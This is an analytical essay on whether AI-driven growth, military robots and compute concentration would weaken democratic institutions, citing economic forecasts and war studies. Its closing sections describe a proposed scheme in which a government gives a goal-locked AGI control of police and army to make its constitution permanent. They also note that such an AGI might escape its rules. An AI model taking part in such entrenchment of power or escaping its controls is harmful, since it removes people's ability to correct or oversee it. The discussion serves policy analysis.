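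Others doubt that democracies have any advantage in war. Desch, in *Democracy and Victory*, reviewed major wars since 1815 and concluded that the type of government hardly affects who wins. According to the Belfer Center, which published the replies, Reiter and Stam objected that he had excluded too many cases, and David Lake thought his test was unfair. Ajin Choi argued that democracies make better allies, because their decisions are easier to observe and more people have to agree before a government can change course. In *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?*, Downes (2009) reanalysed Reiter and Stam's data. Once he counted draws and separated countries that joined a war late from those in it at the start, democracies were no longer significantly more likely to win.

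Hungarian Conservative's opinion article *How Democracies and Autocracies Fight Wars* argues that democracies usually go to war with more material power on their side. If so, their record in war comes partly from being rich and having rich allies. There are relatively few major wars to study, and the results change with how a handful of countries are classified, so any advantage from democracy itself is probably modest.

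Robots would remove any advantage democracies gained in war from their soldiers' loyalty. Choosing wars carefully could still help democracies, as long as leaders could lose office and people could criticise their plans. If democracies mostly won because they were richer, future victories would depend on who had the most productive AI.

### Could a slower state survive anyway?

A poor state can still be too dangerous to invade if it has nuclear weapons. Suppose 100 of its warheads survive a first strike, and the attacker's defences have a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. The probability that at least one gets through is 63 per cent. If the defences have a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping each warhead, it is still nearly 10 per cent. AI might help an attacker find submarines and mobile launchers before they fire, but it would have to find almost all of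 them.

A slower-growing state can also do damage without nuclear weapons. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may become more attractive targets for countries that want to harm a rival. An economy that depends on a few enormous sites could be easier to hurt than one that depends on millions of workers.

The Soviet Union collapsed from within, where its nuclear weapons could not protect it. When hardliners attempted a coup in August 1991, the state's survival depended on whether soldiers would obey them. If machines had replaced those soldiers, the hardliners might have won, and economic failure would have been less dangerous to the regime. AI may therefore make closed states less likely to collapse than they were when they relied on people to carry out orders.

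Migration would also threaten illiberal governments less. East Germany's rulers needed the people who were leaving, but a government whose income came from AI could let its critics go and save whatever it had been spending on them. Open countries might be less willing to admit these emigrants if there were no jobs for them. Scientists and engineers are an exception for now, since every leading AI power still competes for them.

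### What is a year's head start worth?

Suppose a closed country begins to grow by 30 per cent a year because of AI, and an open country with an economy of the same size does the same a year later. The closed country's economy will then be 30 per cent larger, which is more than the 20 per cent gain that Acemoglu and colleagues attributed to 25 years of democracy.

The open country can still catch up if its institutions let it grow faster from then on. How long that takes depends on whether the advantage of open institutions grows along with everything else.

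| Growth in the open country | Growth in the closed country | Years to cancel a 30% lead |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 29.5% | 68 |
| 30% | 27% | 11 |
| 30% | 24% | 6 |

In the first row, the advantage stays at half a percentage point, about what democracy seems to have added to growth so far. In the last row, it rises in proportion to the growth rate, since half a point is a fifth of 2.5 per cent and 6 points is a fifth of 30 per cent. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. In the middle row, the open country's economy has grown 19-fold by the time it catches up, and a rival that was ahead until then may have used its lead to win a war or control the supply of chips.

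At 2 per cent growth, by contrast, a country with a half-point advantage would cancel a one-year head start in about four years.

The table assumes that a lead does not itself make a country grow faster. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explains why it might. If AI can do all work, a country can turn output into more robots and computers, which then produce more output. In the essay's simple model, a country's output after t years is

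Y₀ ÷ (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where Y₀ is its initial output and k is a constant. A country's growth rate is then proportional to its size. Let the smaller of two countries start with growth of 10 per cent a year, and the larger, which is 30 per cent ahead, with 13 per cent. After five years the larger country's lead is 86 per cent, and after seven years it is more than four times as large. The formula soon gives infinite output, so it can describe only a limited period, but during that period being first could matter more than having good institutions.

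Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade share the benefits of each other's growth. A leading country would need more than half of world output to leave everyone else behind on its own. The United States has about a quarter, but together with its allies it has more than half. The essay also points out that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution.

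Copying is a bigger obstacle. American companies would compete to sell their AI abroad, and most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. Workers in a German factory might learn from an American system how to build better robots, but the robots would then be in Germany. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* concludes that one country could do so only through a large, coordinated effort to stop others from copying it. A reader of the essay replied that secrets would leak much less once AI did the research, because no human employees would know them. In that case, even a small country might outgrow the rest if it had a long enough head start and nobody attacked or embargoed it.

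Japan and South Korea caught up with the leaders by copying them, but other countries have fallen further behind. Britain's income per person was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today, according to the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) suggests that the leaders in AI could pull away from other countries in the same way.

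### How fast might AI make economies grow?

Most economists expect growth far below 30 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 leading economists between October 2025 and February 2026. Their median forecast for American growth was 2.5 per cent a year, although they expected AI to improve a great deal by 2030. They gave a 14 per cent chance to a rapid scenario in which AI could run businesses as well as a competent chief executive and robots could do nearly all industrial tasks. In that scenario, they forecast growth of only 3.5 per cent in 2050, with an 80 per cent range of 1 to 7 per cent. The full paper found that the median employee of an AI company also expected 2.5 per cent growth.

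The economists thought power stations and data centres would take years to build, businesses would adapt slowly, and jobs that still needed people would hold back everything else. Acemoglu's estimate is lower still. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) converts it to 0.12 percentage points of extra growth a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula but reached a very different answer because they made different assumptions about its inputs, according to the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*.

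Forecasts from people close to the AI industry can be ten times as high. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has suggested growth of 10 to 15 per cent, and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks 30 per cent or more is possible within the decade. Moll and Imas believe AI's abilities are already exploding, but they consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and think 4 to 5 per cent is more reasonable. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), growth reaches 15 per cent by 2030 only in the "extreme" scenario, in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and the labour share falls from 60 to 45 per cent.

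So far AI's effects on economic output are small. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by only about 0.3 per cent, because companies import most of the equipment. That figure leaves out any productivity gains from using AI, which he thinks are just beginning to appear.

Over a longer period, fast growth is harder to rule out. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* judged 30 per cent annual growth by 2100 plausible but far from certain, and noted that it would be unprecedented. At 3.5 per cent growth, a one-year head start in AI would add much less to income than the 10 to 15 per cent that democracy has probably added. At 15 per cent growth, it would add about as much. Early access to AI would therefore raise income more than democracy has, for a time, only if growth became much faster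 than most economists expect.

### Who has the computing power?

The United States has most of the chips that could provide such a head start. Epoch AI estimates from customs data that the country accounts for 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022, and 78 per cent of that added in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 per cent of the chips but 10 per cent of the computing power, because many of its chips are weaker.

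Smuggling makes China's share of the world's AI computing power uncertain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, smuggled chips may have supplied about a third of China's total by then. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that China will have around 15 per cent in 2031 and Europe around 5 per cent, which would leave the United States with a little under 70 per cent.

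Institutions help determine who gets computing power, but elections may not be the important part. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) modelled the finances of data centres in different countries and found that how quickly they could get electricity mattered most. A one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled. The United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a federation of monarchies, ranked highest, and Germany, a democracy, ranked last. But a one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India.

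Cheap energy does not seem to be enough to attract customers for computing power. Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, compared 85 countries in a model for the World Bank and found that the cost of producing computing power differed by only 12 to 20 per cent between them, because chips cost much the same everywhere. Customers' doubts about a country's laws or politics could therefore easily cancel out the benefit of cheap power. Buyers wanted stable regulation, enforceable rules for data and friendly relations with their own governments. An open society is better placed to provide some of these, but the UAE's position suggests that a monarchy can provide enough of them to compete.

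### Would rivalry force rulers to stay open?

The best argument that open institutions will survive under AI is that rulers might need them to keep up with rival countries. If free entry and independent courts still raised output, a country that abolished them would fall behind and become vulnerable to its rivals, as Austria did in 1866. Competition between countries would then give rulers a reason to keep these institutions, as workers' bargaining power used to, even if nobody valued workers or believed in liberty.

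This argument applies only to institutions that raise output. A ruler could keep courts that protect investors and let new AI companies compete, while ending elections and closing newspapers. If openness raises output mostly through a few industries, rivalry might preserve it only in those industries.

Some rulers would also accept slower growth in exchange for more control. The ruler in the earlier example, whose country had a labour share of 10 per cent, refused a reform that would have raised output by 0.8 per cent because it cut the chance of staying in power by 1.5 per cent. The reform would be worth accepting if it also reduced the chance of losing power to a foreign enemy by more than 0.7 percentage points. But a ruler with a secure nuclear arsenal may gain almost no extra protection from foreign enemies and so still refuse the reform, roughly as North Korea's rulers have done for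 decades.

If one power came to dominate the world, it would have no rival to fear. That power might be democratic. According to the Forethought essay, this would most likely happen if the United States and its allies extended their controls on AI chips until they outgrew authoritarian countries. They would then have won by keeping technology from others, whether or not their institutions made better use of it. The essay also warns that a small group that had seized control of the American government would find the necessary coordination easier. The United States could therefore stop being an open society before it became dominant.

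Closed states could also agree not to compete. After 1815, the monarchs of Russia, Austria and Prussia promised to help each other against revolutions, but they remained rivals, and fifty years later Prussia beat Austria in a war. An agreement to avoid growth would be even harder to keep, because each member would gain by secretly breaking it. It would also fail if open countries outside it kept growing, unless the members' weapons were enough to keep those countries out. AI might prevent cheating by monitoring and enforcing the agreement, but that would not solve the problem of growth in outside countries.

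### Could AGI make a political order permanent?

Closed regimes have usually had trouble with succession. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that as long as totalitarian states have freer rivals, they must expose their future leaders to outside influences or fall dangerously behind (quoted in Econlib 2005). Gorbachev had travelled in Western Europe and Canada before he took power. Caplan later gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand (quoted in Econlib 2008).

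AGI could remove the problem of succession. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill summarises a method proposed by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman:

1. A government trains an AGI to understand a constitution and makes enforcing it the AGI's goal.
2. It gives the AGI control of the police and army, or builds all military and police machines to obey the constitution.
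3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single attack can destroy it.
4. It regularly reloads the original copy to check that newer versions still have the same goal.

Two rival countries could use the same method to enforce a treaty, provided each could inspect the other's machines. MacAskill also considers leaders who live indefinitely and governments that design citizens to support them. He thinks a closed state might last indefinitely even without a world government, if technology made defence much easier than attack. Castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary advantage because someone eventually invented a way past them, but a defensive advantage could be permanent if there were nothing left to invent.

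A regime would not need all of this at the start. It might secure itself for 10 years, use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity", and it works only if the risk of losing power falls fast enough. If that risk is 10 per cent in the first period and halves in each later one, the regime has about an 81 per cent chance of lasting forever. If the risk stays at 10 per cent, the regime has only a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten periods.

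80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* points out that such a regime would first have to dominate a large part of the world, and then eliminate foreign competition, resistance at home and social change. It would also need an AGI that reliably kept the goal it was given, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. A mistake in the constitution could become as permanent as the rest of it, and an AGI powerful enough to enforce the rules might be able to escape them.

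The same technology could preserve a liberal order. MacAskill suggests that if the United States led the way to superintelligence and built its constitutional values into AGI-enforced institutions, the country's founders would have shaped the very distant future. But voters could not correct a permanent constitution, and it would fix in place whatever balance of power existed when AGI began enforcing it.
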